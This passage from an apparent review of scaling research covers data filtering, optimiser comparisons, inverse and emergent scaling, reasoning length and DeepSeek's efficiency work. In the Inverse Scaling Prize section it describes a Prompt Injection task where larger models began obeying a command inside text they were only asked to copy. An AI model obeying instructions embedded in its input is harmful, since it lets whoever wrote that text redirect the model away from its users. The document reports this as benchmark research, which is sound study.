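To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added web pages from outside the pool, with the words on each page shuffled. The smallest model did worse with any amount of this text. The model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than without it, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as normal text. With eight times as much, it was still doing worse than without it when training stopped at 100 billion tokens, though its loss was continuing to fall.

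Pages with shuffled words still carry information. If "The capital of France is Paris" loses its word order, "France" and "Paris" still occur together. A second kind of junk, random strings of letters, carries no information. It did little harm to large models but brought no consistent benefit.

A large model can apparently learn to handle junk separately from everything else. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank r of the matrix is the number of separate patterns it can hold. If the data contain patterns of strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, and the inputs show which pattern applies, the lowest possible error above the unavoidable noise is

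σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

Suppose a dataset contains a junk pattern of strength 3 and a useful pattern of strength 2. A model of rank 1 can fit only one pattern, so it fits the stronger junk pattern and misses the useful one, which leaves an error of 4. Filtering out the junk fixes this, but so does raising the rank to 2, because the model can then fit both patterns.

This works only if the model can recognise the junk. The model trained on shuffled text lost its advantage on the first word of a page, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled. False statements in ordinary prose would be a bigger problem, since they look just like true ones. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages on four exam subjects, and pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. That is reassuring about those subjects, but the check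 was very brief.

### The same reversal with images

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already found a reversal in models that learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs, a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fitted best. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model given the filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than the model given the whole pool. After about 450 million, the model given the whole pool was ahead. By then it had seen each pair three or four times, while the other model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

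Goyal and colleagues describe the cause with a scaling law in which error falls as n^b, where n is the number of examples seen and b is negative. Each repetition weakens the exponent:

b_(k+1) = b · (1/2)^(k/τ).

Here b_(k+1) is an example's exponent the (k + 1)th time the model sees it, and τ is the exponent's half-life, measured in repeats. If τ is 10, the exponent is half its original value on the 11th viewing. Good data start with a stronger exponent, but it weakens sooner in a small set because the model repeats each example more often.

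The standard benchmark for these filters had fixed the compute budget at 128 million examples, on the implicit assumption that the ranking would hold at other budgets. Training five times as long on the same pool reversed the ranking. The model stayed the same size, so repeating the data was enough by itself to cause the reversal. In the text experiments, the reversal also required a large enough model.

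Both studies trained models repeatedly on a fixed pool of text, so their results depend on data being scarce. They give no reason to stop filtering to a developer who has enough good text for a single pass.

### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

Mohri and colleagues also estimated the crossing point, the amount of compute at which training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on its RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool to reach the crossing point, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten through one of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The researchers fitted one trend assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes through the pool. Both put the crossing point for the whole archive near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train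 Grok 4. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

The agreement gives only limited support to the figure of 10^30. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the archive about 40 times over. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The fit also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. Duplicate pages are probably rarer in a small sample than in the full archive, and the experiments left out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and later training stages. The reversal is well supported for small, fixed pools, but the figure of 10^30 is a rough guess. It implies that filtering will remain worthwhile for years.

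### What an optimiser does

Once backpropagation has computed the gradient of the loss, the optimiser decides how far to move each parameter. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times a small number η, called the learning rate. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, instead updates each parameter w by

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w,

where m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v is a running average of the gradient's square. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls the parameter towards zero at a rate set by λ. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 100 and another has one of 0.01, the simple rule moves the first 10,000 times as far. AdamW moves both by about η.

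AdamW treats every parameter separately, whereas Muon, introduced in 2024, works on a layer's whole weight matrix. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix. This average can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths of the separate directions in which the gradient pushes the layer. Muon drops Σ and moves the weights along UVᵀ. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, all three become 1, so the layer also learns from the weak directions. Soap and Kron, two other recent optimisers, also use matrices.

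### Ten challengers to AdamW

Many papers had reported that a new optimiser trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.13, 0.3, 0.52 and 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no further change helped. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative.

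Wen and colleagues found no optimiser more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were all matrix-based, and their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the advantage no longer appeared in benchmark scores, which averaged 67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon, a matrix-based optimiser. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For a model of fixed size, however, training on more data increased the speedup.

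Much of the difference from earlier claims came from how the AdamW baseline was tuned. Many papers had trained AdamW with a recipe based on GPT-3's. Wen and colleagues made it up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. A new optimiser with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW without being any better. Using the same settings for every optimiser doesn't make the test fair either, since the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion.

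A comparison can mislead even when the baseline has been tuned. Sophia is one of the optimisers with a reported twofold gain, and its developers did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

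### The reply from Muon's users

Large developers adopted Muon anyway. In February 2025 Moonshot AI published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also used it. These models show that Muon works at that size, but not how much compute it saves, because nobody has published a matching version of any of them trained with AdamW.

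The controlled comparisons disagree:

| Study | Parameters | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 2 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |

The last row comes from *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, in which Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group at New York University, argue that the gain shrinks when researchers choose the wrong settings for larger models. They tuned each optimiser on their smallest model, then adjusted the learning rate for larger models by a formula and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 with these adjustments, but quickly vanished when they left both settings unchanged as the models grew.

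This is a plausible explanation of the falling gain, because Wen and colleagues did not rescale Muon's weight decay for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. They had concluded from their smaller models that only the learning rate needed retuning. Their later work also supports this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) dropped weight decay for most of the weight matrices and held each matrix at a constant overall size. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while ordinary Muon was still only about 1.1 times as fast. At 8 billion parameters, the new version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team had chosen the settings for both by hand.

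The largest published comparison, Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), used mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, trained with up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW at both sizes. On benchmarks, the larger model averaged higher with Muon than with AdamW on programming (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The Muon run also used batches twice as large, so the optimiser was not the only difference.

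Khona and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for Muon, and they see its main benefit as working well with large batches. It kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more GPUs and finish sooner, a benefit that counting tokens doesn't measure. A small laboratory that trains with small batches would hardly notice this advantage.

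Muon's extra arithmetic offsets some of the saving. *Gram Newton-Schulz* warns that this overhead grows rapidly with model size. In Nvidia's measurements, however, training ran only about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW for Kimi K2, and about 4% slower for a model with 30 billion parameters. Even a 1.1-fold gain would outweigh either slowdown.

Muon's pretraining gain is therefore probably real but well below a factor of 2, and at least part of its decline with scale is due to the settings researchers used. The prediction that Muon would do worse than its rival at 7 billion parameters looks doubtful, although the runs at 8 billion and above did not test it directly because they used modified versions of Muon or different models.

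### Reversals, shrinking gains and weak baselines

Sophia, Muon and strict data filters can look the same in a list of past results, because each did well in a small test and disappointed later. Repeating the small test with a well-tuned baseline distinguishes them. Sophia's gain disappears at the original scale, so it was never real. Muon's gain remains but is smaller than reported, and finding out whether it shrinks with scale requires larger models. Strict filters still outperform the baseline in the small test, and their harm appears only when a larger model trains for longer on the same text.

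Muon's advantage may also reverse, though not in pretraining loss. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters, then trained them further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning). They measured how well each model learned the new material and how much of its earlier ability it lost. Models pretrained with Muon had the better trade-off between the two when there was little pretraining data, but models pretrained with AdamW had the better one when there was more, even though Muon always had the lower pretraining loss.

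On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW took the lead at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter (about 10 billion tokens) for the smallest model and at only 10 tokens per parameter (about 6 billion tokens) for the largest. The point varied between datasets, but it came earlier in larger models on all four tested.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily small changes alter a model's predictions. They take the model's score for the right token, subtract the average score of the wrong ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the right token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means that fine-tuning is less likely to give a wrong token the highest score. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining, and models trained with AdamW had it after long pretraining. This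 is consistent with the reversal, but the ratio did not always switch at the same point as the optimisers' ranking, because the ranking also depends on pretraining loss.

Comparing only pretraining loss would not have revealed this at any scale. Developers now often train on hundreds of tokens per parameter, well beyond the crossing point for the largest model in the study. But that model had only 600 million parameters, and nobody has shown whether Kimi K2 or GLM-5 would have been easier to fine-tune if their developers had used AdamW.

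## Tasks on which larger models do worse, recover or suddenly succeed

Growing compute can reverse the ranking of two methods, and it can also reverse the progress of a single one. When developers train one design at several sizes, the larger models nearly always predict text better. On particular tasks, however, scores can follow other patterns:

- Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. One test item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is now 4, but larger models more often choose 3.
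- U-shaped scaling means that performance falls and then recovers. In one item, a player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and happens to win. The model has to judge whether the bet was a good decision. Some mid-sized models did worse on such items than small ones, while the largest did best.
- Threshold scaling means that performance stays near zero or chance up to some size and then rises. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions right until they had about 13 billion parameters.

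### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe a public contest they ran to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, results from GPT-3 models of several sizes, and an argument that the task mattered. The organisers then ran the questions on other model families, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

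Hired workers also answered a sample of the questions and agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on every winning task. This check was necessary because marking right answers as wrong can produce inverse scaling.

Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000. None won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, and many were ruled out because they did not show that the failure had serious consequences outside the test. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for larger models doing worse.

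| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model chooses "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog, and he has no dog. The model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet |
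| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Asked what a beagle is not, the model chooses "dog" |
| Worked examples are correct but misleading | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | In the examples, every good bet won and every bad one lost, so the model judges bets by their outcome |

Performance on the Prompt Injection task followed an inverted U. Models had to copy or capitalise a sentence that contained a command, without obeying the command. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then got worse as they began to obey. Anyone who had stopped testing there would have expected performance to keep improving.

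### How a distractor produces a U shape

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about five times as much as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models got larger, and on one it improved with every increase in size.

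| Task (accuracy, %) | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, which models learn first. Suppose a question has two options and the distractor always leads to the wrong one. If a model does the real task with probability t, does the distractor with probability d, and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is

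t + ½(1 − t − d) = ½ + ½(t − d).

A small model that can do neither task scores 50%. A mid-sized model with d = 65% and t = 5% scores 20%, and a large model with d = 5% and t = 80% scores 87.5%. The mid-sized model scores lower than the small one because it has learned the distractor task but has barely learned the real one. These figures are close to the Hindsight Neglect results, where the distractor task is checking whether the player won and the real task is working out the expected value. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

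Many of the recoveries were incomplete. On Memo Trap and Modus Tollens, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. The small model's perfect score on Modus Tollens is also weak evidence that it could reason logically, because the right answer to every question was "yes", and a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%.

The trend also depended on the prompt. Adding one worked example made the trend U-shaped or flat on all four remaining inverse tasks. On Into the Unknown, which asks which of two facts would help answer a question, the largest model scored 36.7% without an example and 47.9% with one. It scored 83.4% when the example also included the reasoning.

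### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but still did worse than chance on Memo Trap. By 2025, several of the tasks were nearly solved. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before answering. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Memo Trap was a partial exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without.

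Researchers have since found other tasks where larger models do worse. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 models that answer questions about images. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons within a model family, the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one. On a jigsaw task, for example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, 22 points more than one with 32 billion. In most of the affected cases, accuracy changed direction as models grew instead of falling steadily.

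Chance could explain many of the weaker cases, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and image processing, so size may not be the cause.

Some failures come from how larger models answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than much larger ones. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3. On the school mathematics problems in this group, the large models went from 13 points behind the small ones to 8 points ahead. Hakim had selected problems that large models tended to get wrong with the original prompt,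 so almost any change of prompt might have helped them somewhat. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent inverse scaling came from long-winded answers rather than a lack of ability.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes examples with written-out reasoning, and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

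The PaLM experiments show the same pattern. On Resisting Correction, where the model must copy a sentence exactly, including its error, reasoning reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 96.1% to 0.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed on that task and rose 24 points on Memo Trap. Some of the small model's drop may be due to scoring. With reasoning, the model had to write its answer in a set format, but without reasoning, the researchers only compared the probabilities of the options.

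By December 2022, there was already evidence that training could lower the size at which models begin to benefit from working step by step. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes at which various techniques began to help. Chain-of-thought prompting helped with mathematical word problems from 68 billion parameters, while training on written-out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition from only 40 million. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from that December, suggested that it might be better to use large models for general reasoning than to train small ones for specific tasks, which was reasonable for models that were only prompted.

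Addition is a much narrower task, so the two figures do not measure the same threshold. But the addition result already gave researchers reason in 2021 to suspect that small models lacked suitable training, not just capacity. DeepSeek later trained small models successfully on R1's reasoning, which supports this, although a much larger model was needed to produce the examples.

In one 2022 study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and those with about 100 billion perform better. Other researchers soon used it to improve smaller models of a different design.

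### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that extrapolating the scores of small models could not have predicted such abilities. They also noted that the threshold for a task can differ between models. Arithmetic scores jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

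*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make steady progress look sudden.

In the earlier example, any mistake ruins a ten-step problem. If mistakes are independent, a model with accuracy p per step succeeds with probability p^10, so raising p from 80% to 95% raises success from about 11% to about 60%. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute halves the per-step error rate.

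| Relative compute | Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 9.75 | 78% |

At the smallest scale, a 100-question test would record no successes more than half the time. A researcher who scored only whole tasks might conclude that the model had no relevant ability. One who scored individual steps could have seen the error rate halve between the first two scales and predicted the rest of the table, provided the trend continued.

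Real models behave partly like this. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems and found that larger models got the sequence of digits increasingly right, with no sudden jump. Wei and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that, on six tasks, the loss on the right answer improved in small models even while their scores stayed near zero or chance.

But the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, by the probability models assigned to the right option. This measure gives partial credit, yet scores still rose suddenly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

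A flat average can also hide opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) divided the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, so the average stayed roughly flat. Performance on the easy questions later dipped, and the average rose sharply once models improved on both groups.

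Some thresholds follow from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric cannot make success on this task gradual, although such clear-cut limits may be rare outside artificial tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for long answers with all-or-nothing scoring. It is about whether researchers can predict a jump, not whether the jump matters. A user who needs all ten steps done correctly gains a great deal when success rises from 11% to 60%, even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly.

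### How often task scores are predictable

To find out how common irregular trends are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. They checked whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. Scores followed one closely on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

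Results on the same task could also be regular in one study and irregular in another. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used a different number of answer choices and other model designs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested were too similar in loss. The trend was clearer in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses.

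The 39% figure describes one list of tasks in one experimental setup, so it is not the chance that a new task will be predictable. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better measurement may remove some of the irregularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that carefully chosen metrics reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

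Developers can also use more compute by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Gema and colleagues built tasks on which this reduces accuracy. In one, the model must count two fruits, an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length about prompts with irrelevant mathematics. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

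DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractions. But the researchers measured this by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. A model may write more when it is already getting a question wrong, so the length could be a result of the error instead of its cause. When the researchers controlled length through the prompt, R1 showed no such drop.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.

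Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems. Accuracy also stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning on most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so most of the errors that grew with training compute did not grow with reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can also hurt performance on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model that does poorly with a long reasoning budget may therefore still succeed with a short one.

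### What a failure at one size supports

Researchers can measure a failure correctly and still misjudge its cause. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

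The failure supported a conclusion about GPT-3 with particular prompts. It could not show whether the design or the scale was responsible. How much a failure reveals about larger models depends on its form:

- If a model scores at chance and partial-credit measures show no improvement across smaller sizes, there is no trend to extrapolate. Larger models may succeed or fail.
- If whole-task success is near zero but individual steps are improving, researchers have good reason to expect success at a larger scale and can estimate when.
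- If a model scores well below chance, it has learned something that leads it to wrong answers. Examining those answers may reveal a distractor, in which case recovery is plausible but not assured.
- If a worked example, a shorter answer or further training fixes the failure, then the model's size was not the limit.

We can't assume that scale will eventually fix every failure. PaLM's largest model scored only 0.1% on Pattern Match Suppression with the original prompt, and Wei and colleagues counted dozens of tasks in one large benchmark collection on which even the biggest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Lists of emergent abilities include only tasks on which some model has succeeded, so they can't show how often failures turn into successes.

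## Efficiency research when compute is restricted or grows slowly

More compute eventually made many of the methods described so far work, but only for developers who could get the chips. Others have to use their compute more efficiently, and the value of research that helps them do so depends on how long they would otherwise wait for more compute to provide the same gain. When compute grows 4.1 times a year, a method with a 3.5-fold efficiency gain saves about eleven months of waiting. The same method saves about three years for a developer with a flat budget, who relies on chips getting 1.49 times better per dollar each year. If that developer can't buy better chips at all, waiting won't provide the gain.

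### DeepSeek-V3 under export controls

DeepSeek is the best-known developer working under compute restrictions. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold the H800 there, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, until new rules covered it too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been.

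Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe how DeepSeek designed the model around its hardware. To save memory, they compressed what the attention layers store. An attention layer runs many copies of the attention calculation side by side, called heads, and each normally has its own keys and values. V3 computes a short list of numbers for each token and derives all the keys and values from it:

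c_t = W_down · h_t, keys = W_key · c_t, values = W_value · c_t.

Here h_t is the layer's input for token t, c_t is the short list, and the three matrices are learned during training. The model stores only c_t and a small extra key that records the token's position, which together take about 70 KB per token, or 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 stores 9 GB, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 66 GB.

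Expert layers reduced the arithmetic per token to about a tenth of Llama's. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The smaller numbers take half the memory but can have only 256 values, so rounding errors are a greater risk. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nobody had previously shown that 8-bit training worked in such a large model. Because the connections between chips were slow, DeepSeek wrote software that sent tokens between chips while the chips were computing.

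| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training compute per token | 250 billion FLOP | 2,448 billion FLOP |
| Attention memory per token | 70 KB | 516 KB |
| Final training run | 2.788 million H800 hours | 30.84 million H100 hours |

Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours, on better chips, and V3 did about as well or better on benchmarks. Most of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the second row, because both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The reported hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and concludes that V3 is consistent with earlier scaling laws.

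### What the final-run figure omits

V3's final training run cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of building the cluster. It includes only 5,000 GPU-hours for training after pretraining. At that stage V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose own training isn't counted. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of what another developer would pay to repeat the run with a finished recipe.

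The low figure also doesn't show that export controls made DeepSeek efficient. OpenAI faced no such controls, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, at 2.1 million H100 hours. The comparison with Llama 3 partly reflects Meta's cautious decision to keep that model dense.

Many of V3's ideas also came from elsewhere. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 listed for V3. Barnett thinks even this share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

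### Does scarcity produce better ideas?

Economists argue that firms put more effort into saving an input when it becomes scarce, an effect called induced innovation. But companies with plenty of compute also have reason to save it. Saving 10% on V3's final run was worth about $560,000. At the same hourly price, saving 10% on Llama's would have been worth about $6.2 million. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds such savings, most of them around 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a few 10-fold. Amodei also said that companies typically spend the savings on training better models.

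Scarcity probably affects which savings developers look for more than how inventive they are. DeepSeek worked hard on communication between chips, where the H800 was weakest. A company with faster connections would have gained less from the same work. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that restrictions change what engineers work on, but much weaker evidence that they make engineers more inventive.

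### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's more recent efficiency work has focused on long texts. In its V4 models, some attention layers merge the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then use only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the merged entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the compute per generated token and 10% of the attention memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. DeepSeek wants these savings partly because models that reason at length produce very long texts.

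*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model with 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. Most prompt tokens skip most of the decoder's computation, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. Its layers also share keys and values, which are stored at only 4 bits per number.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP. This is three times as much as V3 but about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model only three to six months behind the best closed models of early 2026, based on reasoning benchmarks. V4-Pro trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge.

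A short lag doesn't show that efficiency can fully replace compute, because developers who follow others have help that a developer at the frontier lacks. Followers can see which approaches have worked and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI suggests that such training may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

### Multi-query attention and compute-dependent advances

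V3's compressed memory had a simpler predecessor, multi-query attention, which Google introduced in 2019. All the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so a layer with 32 heads stores 1/32 as much as it would if each head had its own.

In a translation test cited by Foley and colleagues, the method cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while quality (28.5 BLEU points compared with 28.4) and training time barely changed. They nevertheless write that the benefit was not immediately apparent, because researchers first tested the method mainly on small models that had enough memory. Anyone who looked only at training would have seen no reason to adopt it. The method became valuable once developers ran much larger models for many users, and memory, not arithmetic, limited how fast those models could generate text. Researchers could have predicted the saving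 in 2019 by counting the stored numbers, though they could hardly have known how much text people would want models to generate.

Foley and colleagues use the method as an example of a compute-dependent advance, meaning a scale-dependent one with little or no benefit at low compute. Their compute-independent advances are roughly scale-invariant. To test the distinction, they added several methods to a scaled-down GPT-2, which had about 165 million parameters according to Josephson, a member of the team. Three of the methods were supposed to be compute-independent:

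- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers passing through a layer to keep training stable.
- Rotary embeddings encode the order of the tokens by rotating their queries and keys.
- FlashAttention gets the same result as ordinary attention while moving less data in and out of the GPU's memory.

| Method | Estimate from earlier papers | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 2.2–2.4 |
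| Rotary embeddings | 1.7 | 1.4–1.5 |
| FlashAttention | 2–4 | 0.7–0.8 |
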